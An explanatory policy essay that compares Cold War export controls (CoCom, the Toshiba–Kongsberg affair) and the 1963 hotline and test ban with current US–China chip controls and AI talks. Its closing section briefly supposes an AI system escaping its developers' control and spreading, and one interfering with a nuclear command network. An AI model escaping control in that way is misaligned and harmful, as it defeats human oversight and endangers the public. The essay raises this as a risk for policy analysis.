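From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris and decided unanimously which goods to withhold. CoCom was based on an informal agreement and could not punish its members.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published estimates of the length of the embargo list in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). The listed items differed in importance, so these estimates are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was.

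| Date | Items on the embargo list | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | CoCom's founding |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Eight months after the armistice |
| August 1954 | 170 | First major review |
| July 1958 | 118 | Further easing |
| August 1965 | 161 | After the Berlin and Cuban crises |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente, a period of better relations |

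The Korean War gives the clearest support for the prediction that allies sacrifice more as rivalry rises. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, shows that the war made Western European governments more willing to wage economic warfare, which American officials had struggled to persuade them to do. Once the fighting stopped, Britain pressed for fewer restrictions. In 1954 the members cut their three lists, two of which covered less strictly controlled goods, from 474 items to 252. In a tacit exchange, the allies agreed to enforce the remaining controls better.

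The Office of Technology Assessment attributed CoCom's early strength to American money instead. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth only $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but Washington never did. Mastanduno finds that the State Department rejected coercion and that its view prevailed.

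The timing supports Mastanduno's account. Between 1949 and 1952, American aid fell from $6.3 billion to $2.4 billion, yet the embargo list more than tripled. If aid had been the main cause, the list should have been longest when the allies received the most aid. The threat to withdraw the remaining aid may still have helped.

Controls on China followed a similar course. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes how CoCom's members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union in 1952 and dropped the extra controls in 1957. Japan agreed to follow American embargoes only under "intense pressure" from the US defence secretary. After the Korean War, Japan and the European allies wanted the extra controls removed, while South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines wanted to keep them. The governments that felt most threatened were the most willing to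 keep the controls, which fits Coser and Stein's view that an outside threat unites a group only under certain conditions.

### When Washington weakened its own embargo

In the 1970s the length of CoCom's list became a misleading measure of how strict the embargo was. The list barely changed during détente, but members could ask for permission to sell items on it, and the value of the sales CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. The United States, which had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, made about half of the approved requests from 1971 to 1975. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

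Washington's requests encouraged other members to make their own, and some ignored CoCom altogether. Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales create a similar problem today, since Washington is asking its allies to give up sales while approving its own.

Tension rose again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and martial law in Poland in 1981, but this time the allies did not unite. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Fear had risen more in the United States than in Europe, and the allies quarrelled when the American government tried to force a common policy on them.

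### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In 1987 the United States discovered that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling equipment. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Both companies' governments had approved the sales based on how the companies described the goods, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*.

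Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. This is the kind of free riding one would expect when several allies can supply the same good.

Members of Congress wanted to punish both companies. The Reagan administration opposed their bills and instead urged allied governments to strengthen their controls, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1987). CoCom's members met in January 1988 to toughen enforcement and shorten the list of controlled products. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reports that officials hoped this would dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions. According to Bown (2023), the congressional backlash also nearly stopped a reform of American export controls. Reagan signed a much-revised version only in August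 1988.

Japan changed its behaviour after the scandal. A year later, the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported much tighter enforcement. Nearly three years after the scandal, the US National Academies found that Tokyo still seemed committed to stricter controls, even though changes in Eastern Europe had begun to undermine the case for CoCom.

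Rivalry is a poor explanation for this, because American–Soviet relations were improving. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. Pressure from Washington and embarrassment in Tokyo explain the timing better. The affair supports those who expect the MATCH Act's threats to work, but Japan was enforcing rules it had already accepted, while the Act would impose rules the Dutch reject.

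### Why allied cooperation is harder now

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why CoCom had an easier task than today's controls. The Soviet Union threatened nearly all of CoCom's members, whereas China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of the allies' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Finally, CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, while Washington now negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

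Because of these differences, an ally that restricts exports to China today probably gives up more than it would have by restricting the same share of its Soviet trade, so even modest controls can reflect a willingness to cooperate. Proximity to the threat also no longer predicts which allies will cooperate. South Korea supported strict controls on China in the 1950s, when it had just fought a war against Chinese troops. It now fears Chinese retaliation and has done less than the Netherlands, which is much farther from China.

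### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Their leaders had no quick way to communicate. The Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Moscow broadcast some of its later messages on the radio to save time.

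On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters because written messages were less open to misunderstanding than telephone calls. The leaders first used it in a major crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson explained movements of American aircraft in the Mediterranean.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Both superpowers kept testing underground and building missiles.

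The governments reached these agreements eight to ten months after the crisis. Washington and Beijing agreed to resume AI talks about seven months after the truce of October 2025. In both cases dialogue returned after tension fell, while the underlying competition continued. This supports the weak version of the claim, that rivals cooperate when they have to give up little. The Cuban crisis also fits the shared-danger explanation, because it frightened both leaders and gave them a reason to want a better line of communication.

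The test ban fits badly with the idea that each bloc becomes more united as the two stop dealing with each other. France refused to sign it, and China, whose alliance with Moscow was breaking down, denounced it. Cooperation between the superpowers grew while both had trouble with their allies.

A later episode more clearly separates cooperation that requires little sacrifice from cooperation that requires a lot. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks with the United States on nuclear missiles in Europe. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to upgrade the hotline so that it could carry documents and maps. This agreement went against the strong version's prediction that even measures requiring little sacrifice will suffer when rivalry is intense.

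### Where the comparison with AI fails

Lonergan compares the AI talks to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation without limiting either side's weapons. By that comparison, the incident channel resembles the hotline, but Washington and Beijing have agreed on nothing like the test ban.

An AI counterpart to the 1963 test ban would be harder to verify. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, whereas a dangerous training run can look like ordinary work in a data centre. Limits on training would probably require the kind of inspections the treaty avoided.

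Governments also controlled their nuclear weapons themselves, whereas AI accidents usually begin in companies, which may take weeks to notice or report them. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk with disease. This comparison fits a system that escapes its developers' control and spreads, but it fits a deliberate attack less well.

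An attack may also be hard to trace, whereas in 1962 Kennedy knew the missiles in Cuba were Soviet. American and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was attacking, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

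Finally, Trump and Xi have not been through anything together comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. The cargo ship incident came closest, but China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban crisis.
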